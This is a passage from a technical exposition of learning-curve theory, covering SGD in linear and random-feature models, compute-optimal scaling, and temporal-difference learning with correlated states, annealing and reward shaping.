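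The recursion is simpler because each direction affects the others only through one number, $L$. It still has as many variables $c_k$ as there are weights, rather than only a few. The individual $c_k$ do not self-average, because a single run has only one error along each $u_k$.

### A closed equation for the loss

We can use this to eliminate the $c_k$. First we drop $\lambda_k^2c_k/B$, the counterpart of the small term missing from the saddle point for isotropic features. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this is usually safe. In the proportional limit, the term is smaller than the noise from $\lambda_kL$ by a factor of order $N$. If the eigenvalues instead fall off fast enough to have a finite sum, the term is proportional to $\lambda_k^2$, so it is negligible along the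 low-variance directions that dominate the loss late in training.

With the term gone, $c_k$ after $n$ steps is what remains of its initial value $v_k^2$, plus what remains of the noise from each earlier step. Multiplying by $\lambda_k$ and summing over directions gives

$$L_n=F_n+\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}K_{n-1-s}\,L_s,$$

$$F_n=\sum_k\lambda_kv_k^2(1-\eta\lambda_k)^{2n},\qquad K_\tau=\frac{\eta^2}{B}\sum_k\lambda_k^2(1-\eta\lambda_k)^{2\tau}.$$

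This is a discrete Volterra equation, in which the present value of a quantity depends on a weighted sum of its past values. The forcing term $F_n$ is the loss under training with an infinite batch. The kernel $K_\tau$ is the extra loss that remains $\tau$ steps after the noise from one unit of loss enters the weights. The equation is closed in the weaker sense, since the next loss depends on all the previous ones.

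The reduction still works with the dropped term included, because that term involves only direction $k$. Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024) include it in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* by replacing $(1-\eta\lambda_k)^2$ with $(1-\eta\lambda_k)^2+\eta^2\lambda_k^2/B$ in both sums. The equation is then exact for the average loss when the features are Gaussian.

### When training is stable

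The sum of the kernel over all delays is the total extra loss that one unit of loss eventually causes. Summing the geometric series for each direction gives

$$\rho=\sum_{\tau\ge0}K_\tau=\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k}{2-\eta\lambda_k}.$$

Summing the Volterra equation over all steps gives $\sum_nL_n=\sum_nF_n/(1-\rho)$. With finitely many directions and $\eta\lambda_k<2$ in each, the loss therefore goes to zero if $\rho<1$. If $\rho>1$, each unit of loss causes more than one further unit, and the loss grows. For $N$ eigenvalues equal to 1, the condition $\rho<1$ becomes $\eta<2\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, and this upper bound is $2/11$ at $\alpha=0.1$, as before.

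For small step sizes, $\rho$ is close to $\eta\sum_k\lambda_k/(2B)$, so stability depends on the total variance. Many low-variance directions can make training unstable even though each has little effect on the loss. Suppose one direction has variance 1, a thousand others have variance 0.01, and $\eta=1$. Then $\rho=6.03/B$, and training needs at least seven examples per batch. Bordelon and Pehlevan give a simpler condition that is necessary for convergence but not sufficient. When the largest eigenvalue is 1, their condition is $B>\eta\sum_k\lambda_k^2/(2-\eta)$, which a batch of two satisfies in this example.

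The same sum determines how much label noise adds to the final loss. If $L$ includes label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the forcing term gains a constant $\sigma^2$, and the loss settles at $\sigma^2/(1-\rho)$. With one isotropic example per step, $\rho=\eta_0/2$, and subtracting $\sigma^2$ from the final loss gives the earlier result for $C$.

### Power-law learning curves

The eigenvalues of real features often follow a power law, $\lambda_k=k^{-b}$. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) puts $b$ between about 1.8 and 2.2 for typical natural-language embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Suppose that the initial contribution of each direction to the loss is also a power law, $\lambda_kv_k^2=k^{-a}$ with $a>1$. For small steps and little sampling noise,

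$$L_n\approx\sum_kk^{-a}\,e^{-2\eta n k^{-b}}.$$

The exponential is close to zero when $k$ is well below $k^*=(2\eta n)^{1/b}$ and close to one when $k$ is well above it. After $n$ steps, the model has therefore learned roughly the first $k^*$ directions, and the loss is approximately the sum of $k^{-a}$ over the rest. This sum is proportional to $(k^*)^{-(a-1)}$, so the loss falls as $n^{-(a-1)/b}$. Bordelon and Pehlevan obtain the exponent by steepest descent. Replacing the sum by an integral and substituting $u=2\eta nk^{-b}$ also gives the constant:

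$$L_n\approx\frac1b\,\Gamma\Big(\frac{a-1}{b}\Big)\,(2\eta n)^{-(a-1)/b}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers.

For $a=b=2$ and $\eta=0.5$, the loss is 0.089 after 100 steps and 0.0089 after 10,000. At step 100, direction 5 retains 2% of its initial squared error and direction 20 retains 78%. Each tenfold reduction in the loss takes a hundred times as many steps, whereas for isotropic features it takes a fixed number of additional steps. The number of steps needed also depends less on the size of the model. With isotropic features and small batches, it grows in proportion to $N$, but with $b>1$ the total variance stays finite, and adding more low-variance features changes the loss curve very little. This curve is an average over runs, and single runs can scatter around it even in a very large model because a few directions carry much of the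 variance.

Sampling noise can change the exponent. By the same integral, the kernel falls as $\tau^{-(2-1/b)}$. If $a<2b$, it falls faster than the forcing term, and noise eventually multiplies the loss by only a constant, $1/(1-\rho)$. In the example with $a=b=2$, a batch of ten gives $\rho=0.05$ and raises the loss by about 5%. If $a>2b$, the effect of early noise decays more slowly than the initial error, and the loss falls only as $n^{-(2-1/b)}$. With $b=2$ and $a=5$, the infinite-batch loss falls as $n^{-2}$ and the actual loss as $n^{-1.5}$. In this case the target has almost no component along the low-variance directions, but the large residuals at the start push the weights along them, and training corrects this slowly.

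### Tests on images

Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the recursion on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They chose two classes from each, labelled them $+1$ and $-1$, and trained on 4,000 random ReLU features, the clipped pixel combinations described earlier. They measured the eigenvalues and the target's components from the data. The eigenvalues followed a power law, as did the part of the target that remained after removing the leading directions. The predicted loss curves agreed with simulations at several learning rates, batch sizes and levels of label noise. Learning with the same feature map was much slower when they replaced the images with isotropic random vectors of 784 components, the number of pixels in an MNIST image.

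These features aren't Gaussian, but the theory used only their second moments. For general features, the exact loss also depends on fourth moments, which in these tests differed from the Gaussian values by about 5%.

Another test used neural networks with 500 units per layer. When a network is wide enough, its weights change so little in training that its output is nearly a linear function of them. The features are then the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights at the start of training. Bordelon and Pehlevan fitted power laws to the spectra of infinitely wide networks and used them to predict the slopes of the loss curves. In deeper fully connected networks, the eigenvalues decayed more slowly (a smaller $b$) and the target components were similar, so the theory predicted faster learning, which training confirmed. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network had a better loss exponent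 than a fully connected one because its target components decayed faster.

This test is weaker than the one with random features because it checks only the slope. The networks also trained repeatedly on a finite data set, while the theory assumes fresh examples. The figure for these networks labels the fitted quantity $v_k^2$, but the formula for the slope requires $\lambda_kv_k^2$. Confusing the two when repeating the fit changes the predicted exponent by one.

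### Batch size at fixed compute

The same paper compares the loss at different batch sizes when the total number of gradient evaluations, $nB$, is fixed. A batch size of one gives the lowest loss for isotropic features at the optimal step size, but the best batch may be larger for power-law features at a fixed step size. On the MNIST features, with a budget of 100 evaluations, intermediate batches gave the lowest loss averaged over 30 runs. In calculations for $a=2$, $b=0.85$ and 150 evaluations, a batch size of one was best at small step sizes and larger batches were best at large step sizes.

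The Volterra equation explains this pattern. For small steps, the step size $\eta$, batch size $B$ and number of steps $n$ affect the loss only through $\eta n$ and $\eta/B$. Training on batches of ten is then nearly equivalent to training on the same examples one at a time with a tenth of the step size. A larger batch can help if the step size is fixed at a value that would be too noisy for single examples, but reducing the step size would also reduce the noise. When Bordelon and Pehlevan replaced the term that couples the directions with one that acts on each direction separately, the theory no longer predicted the best batch size.

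### Models that see a random projection

The model so far could use every direction in the data, but a random-feature model receives only $N$ random combinations $\psi=F^\top x$ of a longer input vector $x$. The matrix $F$ has independent Gaussian entries of variance $1/N$ and stays fixed during training. The components of $x$ are independent with variances $\lambda_j$. The target is a linear function of $x$ with coefficients proportional to $v_j$, so changing $N$ changes the size of the model but not the task.

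For a given $F$, the features are still Gaussian, so the Volterra equation applies with the eigenvalues of their covariance $F^\top\Lambda F$, where $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of the $\lambda_j$. The part of the target that the model cannot represent acts as label noise. This case is harder because the eigenvalues and eigenvectors now depend on the random matrix $F$.

A deterministic equivalent removes this dependence. It is a non-random matrix that can replace a function of a large random matrix inside traces and similar averages. Atanasov and colleagues use the relation

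$$\Lambda FF^\top\big(\Lambda FF^\top+z\big)^{-1}\simeq\Lambda(\Lambda+\kappa)^{-1},\qquad \kappa\Big[1-\frac1N\sum_j\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\kappa}\Big]=z .$$

The inverse on the left is called a resolvent. The sums in $F_n$ and $K_\tau$ can be written as integrals of resolvents over $z$, so this relation gives the whole learning curve. The limit $z\to0$ describes the best loss that $N$ weights can reach,

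$$L_{\min}=\kappa\sum_j\frac{\lambda_jv_j^2}{\lambda_j+\kappa},\qquad\sum_j\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\kappa}=N .$$

The model captures most of the target along directions with variance well above the threshold $\kappa$, and little along directions with variance well below it. For $a=b=2$ and 1,000 weights, the variance falls below $\kappa$ near direction 637, and the best loss is 0.0025. A model that used the 1,000 highest-variance directions would reach 0.0010, so the random projection makes the best loss about 2.5 times as large.

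For power laws with $b>1$, $\kappa$ is proportional to $N^{-b}$. The best loss falls as $N^{-(a-1)}$ if $a<b+1$, and as $N^{-b}$ if $a>b+1$. In *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, Bordelon and Pehlevan derive the training curves of this model from dynamical mean-field theory, and in their simulations the loss falls as a power of time and then levels off. Their equations contain noise from the batches, which is independent at every step, and noise from the projection, which is correlated across steps because $F$ never changes.

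In practice, random features usually include a nonlinear function after the projection. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) finds that the covariance spectrum of such features has exactly the same power-law exponent as that of the inputs.

### When two resolvents are needed

With fresh examples, we need only one resolvent at a time, even when $F$ is random. If training reuses a fixed set of $P$ examples, the average step depends on their covariance $\hat\Sigma$, while the test loss depends on the true covariance $\Sigma$. The error vector appears on both sides of $\Sigma$ in the test loss, and $\hat\Sigma$ and $\Sigma$ generally do not commute, so we cannot combine the two factors into one function of $\hat\Sigma$. The same problem arises with fresh examples if the features are random and the test inputs have a different covariance from the training inputs.

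Atanasov and colleagues solved it by finding a deterministic equivalent for a product of two resolvents. For a fixed matrix $D$, it is

$$(\hat\Sigma+z)^{-1}D(\hat\Sigma+z')^{-1}\simeq SS'\Big[GDG'+\frac{\frac1P\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma GDG')}{1-\frac1P\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^2GG')}\,G\Sigma G'\Big].$$

Here $G=(\Sigma+\kappa)^{-1}$ and $\kappa=Sz$, with $S=1/[1-\frac1P\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma G)]$, and the primed quantities are the same functions of $z'$. The first term in the brackets is the result for two resolvents from independent data sets. The second is a correction because both resolvents are built from the same examples.

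The correction can be large. For isotropic features with two training examples per feature and $D=I$, the equivalent of $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$ is $2I$ as $z$ and $z'$ go to zero, so the first term gives $4I$ for $\hat\Sigma^{-2}$. The full formula gives $8I$, which is the known result from random matrix theory.

These quantities also appear in dynamical mean-field theory. Atanasov and colleagues show that its response functions, written as functions of frequency instead of time, equal $1/S$ for the corresponding random matrix. The correlation functions correspond to the two-resolvent formula. The two methods therefore give the same learning curves, although the random-matrix calculation does not use response fields or a saddle point.

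### Choosing the size of a model

Researchers can also use the random-feature model to study how to divide a fixed amount of computation between more weights and more training steps. The number of operations in training is roughly the number of steps times the batch size times the number of weights. In an example from Paquette and colleagues with $10^7$ operations, the best size is about 6,400 weights. A model with 1,600 weights levels off at a high loss, and one with 51,200 gets too few steps.

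For $b>1$ and a constant step size and batch size, their results give, up to constant factors,

$$L(n,N)\;\asymp\; n^{-(a-1)/b}+N^{-\min(a-1,\,b)}+N^{-1}n^{-(1-1/b)}+n^{-(2-1/b)} .$$

The first term is the error that gradient descent has not yet removed, and the second is the limit set by the number of weights. The third is present only if $a>b+1$ and arises because the projection spreads a small part of each high-variance direction over many directions that the model learns slowly. The last term is sampling noise.

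When $a<b+1$, only the first two terms matter. For a fixed amount of compute $f\propto nN$, the best choice of $n$ and $N$ makes these two terms equal, which requires $n\propto N^b$ and therefore $N\propto f^{1/(b+1)}$. The other cases follow in the same way.

| Condition, with $b>1$ | Terms that balance | Best number of weights | Loss | Example with $b=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a<b+1$ | remaining error and model size | $f^{1/(b+1)}$ | $f^{-(a-1)/(b+1)}$ | $a=2$: $N\propto f^{0.33}$, $L\propto f^{-0.33}$ |
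| $b+1<a<2b$ | remaining error and spread-out features | $f^{(a-b)/a}$ | $f^{-(a-1)/a}$ | $a=3.5$: $N\propto f^{0.43}$, $L\propto f^{-0.71}$ |
| $a>2b$ | sampling noise and spread-out features | $f^{1/2}$ | $f^{-(2b-1)/(2b)}$ | $a=5$: $N\propto f^{0.5}$, $L\propto f^{-0.75}$ |

In the first example, a thousand times as much computation should go into ten times as many weights and a hundred times as many steps, which reduces the loss to a tenth. A formula with only the first two terms would give the wrong exponents in the other two rows.

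The full classification has seven regions, four of which have $b<1$. In those four, the total variance grows with the dimension of $x$, so the step size must shrink to keep training stable. A batch size of one is best in all seven regions. For $b>1$, the best constant step size is the largest stable one.

In simulations with 200 to 12,800 weights, on the boundary between the last two rows of the table, the measured loss exponent was 0.648, compared with a predicted 0.643. The predicted exponent for the best model size was 0.5, and two ways of estimating it gave 0.508 and 0.525. Paquette and colleagues proved their formulas for the deterministic equivalent but relied on numerical evidence that it accurately replaces the random matrix. They also found that measured exponents were still changing at the largest sizes they could reach in a day on one A100 graphics processor. Exponents fitted to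 experiments of limited size may therefore not hold for much larger models.

The exponent $1/2$ also appears in two of the regions with $b<1$. An exponent of $1/2$ means that the number of weights and the number of examples should grow in proportion, the rule the Chinchilla study found for large language models. Paquette and colleagues describe their result as a theoretical verification of that rule. The match is suggestive, but this is a linear model with fixed features, and for $b=2$ the exponent is $1/2$ only if $a>4$.

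Where sampling noise limits the loss, a different training algorithm might improve the exponent. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) studies this model with momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to each step. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that the loss falls with a significantly better exponent when the momentum schedule matches the exponent of the data. It also measures covariance spectra inside transformers, the networks behind current language models, and finds power laws whose exponents are consistent with the schedules that worked best in practice.

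## Temporal-difference learning with correlated states

In TD learning, successive states in an episode are correlated, and the target for each state includes the model's own prediction for the next state. The models so far instead used batches of independent examples, each with a right answer. Bordelon and colleagues derived a learning curve for TD learning using the same path integral and saddle point as before. Their theory replaces the real features with Gaussian ones that have the same correlations, and assumes that episodes are independent and that every update uses new ones.

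### Correlations within an episode

The theory describes the agent's movements only through the matrices

$$\Sigma(t,t')=\big\langle\psi(s_t)\,\psi(s_{t'})^\top\big\rangle ,$$

where the average is over episodes. They record how each feature at time $t$ varies with each feature at time $t'$. The next state may depend on the whole history of the episode, as long as these averages exist. The average update needs only two combinations of them,

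$$\bar\Sigma=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\Sigma(t,t),\qquad \bar\Sigma_+=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\Sigma(t,t+1),\qquad A=\bar\Sigma-\gamma\bar\Sigma_+ .$$

Suppose that the reward is a linear function of the features, $R(s)=w_R\cdot\psi(s)/\sqrt N$. The average change in the weights is then $\eta(\bar\Sigma w_R-Aw_n)$, which vanishes at

$$w_{\mathrm{TD}}=A^{-1}\bar\Sigma\,w_R .$$

If there are fewer features than states, the values at $w_{\mathrm{TD}}$ generally differ from the true ones, and no amount of training removes the difference. We assume below that the features can represent the true values exactly, so the values at $w_{\mathrm{TD}}$ are the true ones.

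If every feature has variance 1 and correlation $c$ with its value in the next state, and different features are uncorrelated, then $A=(1-\gamma c)I$. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $c=0.8$, the average error shrinks at 0.28 times the rate of ordinary regression. Learning is slower because the target rises with the estimate, as in the three-state example.

### The recursion for the weight errors

Let $e_n=w_{\mathrm{TD}}-w_n$ and $M_n=\langle e_ne_n^\top\rangle$. The theory consists of

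$$\langle w_{n+1}\rangle=\langle w_n\rangle+\eta A\big(w_{\mathrm{TD}}-\langle w_n\rangle\big),$$

$$M_{n+1}=(I-\eta A)M_n(I-\eta A)^\top+\frac{\eta^2}{\alpha T^2}\sum_{t,t'=1}^{T}Q_n(t,t')\,\Sigma(t,t'),\qquad L_n=\frac1N\mathrm{Tr}\,\bar\Sigma M_n .$$

$L_n$ is the mean squared error of the value estimates. The first term in $M_{n+1}$ is the old error that remains after the average step, and the second is the noise from using a finite number of episodes. As explained earlier, the noise term here has $1/\alpha$ where the printed proposition has $1/\alpha^2$. The NeurIPS page for the paper by Bordelon and colleagues lists no correction.

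The size of the noise depends on the covariance of the TD errors, $Q_n(t,t')=\langle\Delta_n(t)\Delta_n(t')\rangle$. With $r_n=w_R-w_n$, the TD error is

$$\Delta_n(t)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\big[r_n\cdot\psi(s_t)+\gamma\,w_n\cdot\psi(s_{t+1})\big],$$

and multiplying two of these together gives

$$Q_n(t,t')=\frac1N\Big\langle r_n^\top\Sigma(t,t')r_n+\gamma\, r_n^\top\Sigma(t,t'+1)w_n+\gamma\, w_n^\top\Sigma(t+1,t')r_n+\gamma^2w_n^\top\Sigma(t+1,t'+1)w_n\Big\rangle .$$

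The first term comes from the gap between the reward and the present estimate, and only this term remains when $\gamma=0$. The last term comes from the estimates for the next states. The two middle terms are usually negative late in training, because a good estimate for the present state partly predicts the next state's estimate and cancels part of it.

All these averages follow from $\langle w_n\rangle$ and $M_n$, so the equations close. They are less compact than the earlier ones because $M_n$ has $N^2$ entries, and Bordelon and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating them can require a lot of computation for large models. However, the noise at each step depends on the weights only through the $T^2$ numbers $Q_n(t,t')$.

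The double sum shows how much a longer episode reduces the noise variance. If the agent visits unrelated states and the features have mean zero, only the terms with $t=t'$ are nonzero, and the variance falls as $1/T$. If the agent never leaves its starting state, all $T^2$ terms are equal, and the variance is the same as for a single transition. For episodes of 50 states, the variances in these two cases differ by a factor of 50.

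Even for Gaussian features, the saddle point leaves something out. The exact recursion also contains

$$\frac{\eta^2}{\alpha T^2}\sum_{t,t'}\big\langle\Delta_n(t')\psi(s_t)\big\rangle\big\langle\Delta_n(t)\psi(s_{t'})^\top\big\rangle ,$$

which involves correlations between the TD error at one time and the features at another. For $T=1$ it is the counterpart of the small term $e_ne_n^\top$ that the saddle point dropped in regression. It adds noise along only a few directions when the model is large and the episodes are short.

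### Why the error stops falling

In the three-state example, the TD errors did not vanish even when every prediction was right. Putting $w_n=w_{\mathrm{TD}}$ into the TD error shows what remains in general:

$$\Delta(t)=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt N}\big[w_{\mathrm{TD}}\cdot\psi(s_{t+1})-g\cdot\psi(s_t)\big],\qquad g=\bar\Sigma^{-1}\bar\Sigma_+w_{\mathrm{TD}} .$$

The vector $g$ gives the best linear prediction of the next state's value from the current features. At the correct weights, the TD error is therefore $\gamma$ times the part of the next state's value that the current state does not determine.

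If each state always leads to the same next state and the features represent the values exactly, the TD error is zero on every transition. The source of the noise then disappears, and the error can fall to zero at a constant step size. (The paper's formula for $Q$ at this point has plus signs on the cross terms where the definition requires minus signs. With plus signs, the source would remain even here.)

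When next states are random, the error settles where each step removes as much error as the noise adds. Setting $M_{n+1}=M_n=M$ gives

$$AM+MA^\top-\eta AMA^\top=\frac{\eta}{\alpha T^2}\sum_{t,t'}Q(t,t')\,\Sigma(t,t') .$$

For small $\eta$, we can evaluate $Q$ at the correct weights, where it is proportional to $\gamma^2$. The plateau for a model of given size is therefore of order $\eta\gamma^2/B$, as Bordelon and colleagues found.

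The plateau depends on $\gamma$ through $A$ and $w_{\mathrm{TD}}$ as well as through the factor $\gamma^2$. With $c=0.8$, $T=1$ and fixed rewards, the plateau for small step sizes is proportional to $\gamma^2(1-c^2)/(1-\gamma c)^3$. Doubling $\gamma$ from 0.45 to 0.9 raises it about 48-fold, compared with fourfold from $\gamma^2$ alone, because the values become larger and the average step corrects errors more slowly.

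Random rewards have a similar effect. If the reward depends on the agent's action but the features describe only the state, the variance of the reward within each state adds to $Q(t,t)$. This contribution remains when $\gamma=0$, where it acts as ordinary label noise.

*A Diffusion Approximation for Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Features under Markovian Noise* finds the same kind of balance for a single unbroken trajectory with one update per transition. Its noise covariance sums the correlations between updates at all time lags, and the lagged terms can raise or lower the total. If the states follow a Markov chain and the features represent its values exactly, the lagged terms vanish at the correct weights, because every TD error there has mean zero whatever happened before. In this case, correlated states can add much noise during learning even though the noise that causes the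 plateau is uncorrelated in time.

### A worked example

We can solve the recursion by hand when each batch contains $B$ single transitions ($T=1$) and the features of the present and next states are independent standard Gaussians. Then $\bar\Sigma=I$, $\bar\Sigma_+=0$ and $A=I$. The present state gives no information about the next one, whose value averages zero, so the value of a state is its own reward and $w_{\mathrm{TD}}=w_R$. A TD learner still adds its estimate of the next state's value to the target, which here adds only noise.

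Let $S=|w_{\mathrm{TD}}|^2/N$ be the squared target weight per feature, and start all weights at zero. The variance of the TD error is $L_n+\gamma^2\langle|w_n|^2\rangle/N$, so

$$L_{n+1}=(1-\eta)^2L_n+\frac{\eta^2}{\alpha}\Big[(1+\gamma^2)L_n+\gamma^2S\big(1-2(1-\eta)^n\big)\Big].$$

The last term in the brackets tends to $\gamma^2S$, and solving for a constant loss gives

$$L_\infty=\frac{\eta\gamma^2S}{\alpha(2-\eta)-\eta(1+\gamma^2)} .$$

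For $\alpha=1$, $\eta=0.1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $S=1$, the plateau is 0.047. Halving the step size lowers it to 0.022. With $\gamma=0$, the loss would be below 0.0001 after 50 steps and would keep falling.

The loss falls from 1 to 0.041 after 27 steps and then, unexpectedly, rises slowly to 0.047. Early in training, the small weights give small estimates for the next states, so the targets contain little noise. As the weights grow towards their correct values, the noise grows too.

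Small batches can produce a much higher plateau than the rule $\eta\gamma^2/B$ predicts. At $\alpha=0.1$ and the same step size, the rule gives about 0.47, but the formula gives 9, nine times the initial loss, because its denominator is close to zero. The denominator reaches zero at $\eta=2\alpha/(\alpha+1+\gamma^2)$, which is 0.105 for $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.1$, compared with 0.182 for regression. Above this step size, the noise that TD learning adds grows faster than the average step can remove it.

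### Oscillation and divergence

The average step can also cause problems, because $A$ is generally not symmetric and its eigenvalues $\lambda$ can be complex. Each step multiplies the average error along an eigenvector by $1-\eta\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is complex, this factor rotates the error as well as shrinking it.

For example, suppose an agent moves around a ring of four states, always in the same direction, and each state has its own feature, scaled so that $\bar\Sigma=I$. For $\gamma=0.9$, the eigenvalues of $A$ are 0.1, 1.9 and $1\pm0.9i$. At $\eta=0.5$, each step multiplies the complex components by 0.67 and rotates them by 42 degrees. They rotate because an overestimate for one state raises the target for the state before it, so errors travel around the ring against the direction of motion as they shrink. An error that is equal in all four states has eigenvalue 0.1 and shrinks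 by only 5% per step.

The average error shrinks when $|1-\eta\lambda|<1$ for every eigenvalue $\lambda$, or equivalently when $\eta<2\,\mathrm{Re}(\lambda)/|\lambda|^2$. If any eigenvalue has a negative real part, no positive step size works. This cannot happen when the states come from the policy's stationary distribution. That distribution is the same at every step, so the present and next features have equal variances, and the correlation between them can't exceed that variance. It follows that $x^\top Ax\ge(1-\gamma)\,x^\top\bar\Sigma x$ for every vector $x$. Wang and Zhang base their convergence proof on a property of this kind.

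Short episodes can break this condition even when the agent follows the policy it is evaluating. In one example, a single feature equals 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. Each episode starts in state 1, moves to state 2 and stays there. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. With $\gamma=0.9$ and one transition per episode, $A=1-0.9\times2=-0.8$, so at $\eta=0.1$ each update multiplies the weight by 1.08. The estimate for state 2 is always twice the estimate for state 1, and training makes no updates from state 2 that could correct it. Longer episodes add updates from state 2, which raise $A$ to $-0.2$ for two transitions, 0 for three, and a positive value for four.

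### Tests on a grid and on synthetic features

Bordelon and colleagues tested the theory on an agent that starts each 50-step episode in the middle of a $17\times17$ grid and moves up, down, left or right at random. The features are bell-shaped bumps centred on different parts of the grid, like the responses of "place cells" in the mammalian hippocampus, and the reward is also a bump. They estimated $\Sigma(t,t')$ from 5,000 sampled episodes and compared the predicted curve with curves from simulations using the real features and Gaussian features with the same correlations. All three curves agreed closely. The theory also worked with polynomial and Fourier features on the same grid.

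The width of the bumps affected both the speed of learning and the final error, and each step size had a best width. With small batches, the error of a single run fluctuated visibly around the predicted curve.

With 20 episodes per batch, the value error fell faster for a dense reward function than for a sparse one. The average error along an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ disappears in a few steps when $|1-\eta\lambda|$ is small, and the dense reward led to faster learning because more of its target weights lay along these fast directions. The features, the agent's movements and the discount factor were the same in both cases, so the difficulty of a task depends on how its value function fits the features.

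To test the plateau, they used 300 synthetic features with

$$\Sigma_{kl}(t,t')=\delta_{kl}\,k^{-1.2}\,e^{-|t-t'|/\tau_k},\qquad \tau_k=\frac{10}{k+1},$$

reward weights $k^{-1.1}$ and, unless they varied them, $\gamma=0.9$ and batches of 10 episodes. Feature 1 has the largest variance but also changes most slowly. Its eigenvalue of $A$ is $1-0.9e^{-0.2}=0.26$, so the average error along it shrinks at about a quarter of the rate that its variance alone would give. The simulated errors levelled off where the theory predicted. The plateaus were lower for larger batches, smaller discount factors and smaller step sizes.

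### Reducing the step size during training

A small step size gives a low plateau but slow learning. A standard remedy, called annealing, is to start with a large step size and reduce it during training. Bordelon and colleagues studied the schedule $\eta_n=\eta_0n^{-\chi}$. When $\chi$ is small, the loss reaches the plateau for the current step size and then falls with that plateau as $n^{-\chi}$. When $\chi$ is large, the steps shrink before the weights reach their targets.

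The isotropic example shows how much the choice matters. The following losses are for 10,000 steps with $\alpha=1$, $\gamma=0.9$, $S=1$ and $\eta_0=0.1$.

| Exponent $\chi$ | Final step size | Loss after 10,000 steps | Main source of the remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.047 | noise |
| 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.0066 | noise |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | noise |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.14 | unlearned part of the target |

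With $\chi=1$, the 10,000 step sizes add up to only 0.98, so the average error is still 37% of its initial value. A larger $\eta_0$ would lower this error. In the simulations with 300 features, an intermediate exponent gave the lowest error after a fixed number of steps, and the theory predicted it well.

### Reward shaping

Reward shaping changes the rewards to make learning faster without changing what the agent should learn. In potential-based shaping, one chooses a function $\phi(s)$ and replaces the reward $R(s_t)$ by

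$$R(s_t)+\phi(s_t)-\gamma\phi(s_{t+1}).$$

When we add up the discounted rewards, each $-\gamma\phi(s_{t+1})$ cancels the $\phi$ term of the next state. Only $\phi$ of the starting state remains, so the value of each state $s$ rises by $\phi(s)$, which we can subtract after training.

Bordelon and colleagues set $\phi(s)=w_\phi\cdot\psi(s)/\sqrt N$, which moves the fixed point to $w_{\mathrm{TD}}+w_\phi$. When $w_\phi$ was parallel to $w_{\mathrm{TD}}$, shaping changed the initial error but not the speed of learning or the plateau. The error fell faster when $w_\phi$ turned the new target towards directions of high feature variance.

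Both results follow from substituting $w'=w-w_\phi$ into the TD error. The shaped error for $w$ equals the unshaped error for $w'$ on every transition. Learning with shaped rewards starting from zero weights is therefore identical to learning with the original rewards starting from $-w_\phi$, apart from the final subtraction of $w_\phi$. Shaping helps if $-w_\phi$ is a good first guess, or if its errors lie along directions that the model learns quickly.

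Shaping with a potential that is linear in the features therefore cannot change the plateau at a constant stable step size, because the plateau does not depend on the starting weights. Bordelon and colleagues list changes in the plateau among the possible effects of shaping, and these could still occur with a potential outside the span of the features.

### MountainCar

The most realistic test used MountainCar, a standard control problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Bordelon and colleagues trained a policy with Q-learning on a table of 42 positions and 28 velocities. The policy was not optimal but always reached the goal within 350 time steps. They then held this policy fixed and estimated its values using TD learning with Fourier features, repeating each experiment with 10 random seeds.

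The value error plateaued at a level proportional to the step size and to $1/B$, as the theory predicts for small steps. This confirms the scaling of the plateau in a problem with realistic dynamics, although they did not compare the whole learning curve with the theory for that problem.

Exact values were not available, so the reference for comparison was the result of 10 million TD updates with a batch size of one and a step size of 0.01. This reference contains some TD noise, and comparing one TD estimate with another cannot reveal errors that both share, such as the error from any part of the value function that the features cannot represent.

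### Finite-time bounds

For linear TD learning with a constant step size, upper bounds on the error typically have a term that decays with time and a floor proportional to the step size. In *A Diffusion Approximation*, the floor is also proportional to the time the states take to decorrelate and to the effective number of noisy directions, which can be of order $N$ in a large model. A batch size proportional to $N$ compensates for this growth, so the plateau in the proportional limit stays finite at a fixed step size.

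The bounds need weaker assumptions about the features. *Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) covers features that duplicate one another, states from a single trajectory, and TD($\lambda$), which also credits each TD error to earlier states. Because many weight vectors can give the same values when features are duplicated, the paper bounds the distance from the learned weights to the nearest such vector. The proof uses no Gaussian assumption or large-system limit.

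The theorem is less precise than the learning curve. For step sizes that shrink as $n^{-\chi}$, with $\chi$ between 0.5 and 1 and suitable constants, its bound on the squared error falls as $n^{-(2\chi-1)}$, up to a logarithm. In the learning curve, the typical error under slow annealing falls as $n^{-\chi}$. At $\chi=0.8$, reducing the error tenfold takes about 46 times as many steps according to the bound and about 18 times as many according to the learning curve. The theorem also leaves its constants unspecified, so we cannot use it to calculate the error after a particular number of steps.

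The theory is more developed for problems with finitely many states and actions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reviews results on how many samples guarantee a given accuracy with high probability, and compares them with lower bounds on the number any algorithm needs.

### What the theory holds fixed

The theory of Bordelon and colleagues covers TD(0) with fresh episodes, fixed features and a fixed policy. The calculation requires a fixed policy because an agent that changed its behaviour as its estimates improved would visit different states, and $\Sigma(t,t')$, $A$ and $w_{\mathrm{TD}}$ would all change during training. In actor-critic methods, one part of the agent estimates values and another adjusts the policy. Bordelon and colleagues suggest that the theory could apply to the value estimates if the policy changes much more slowly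 than the estimates.

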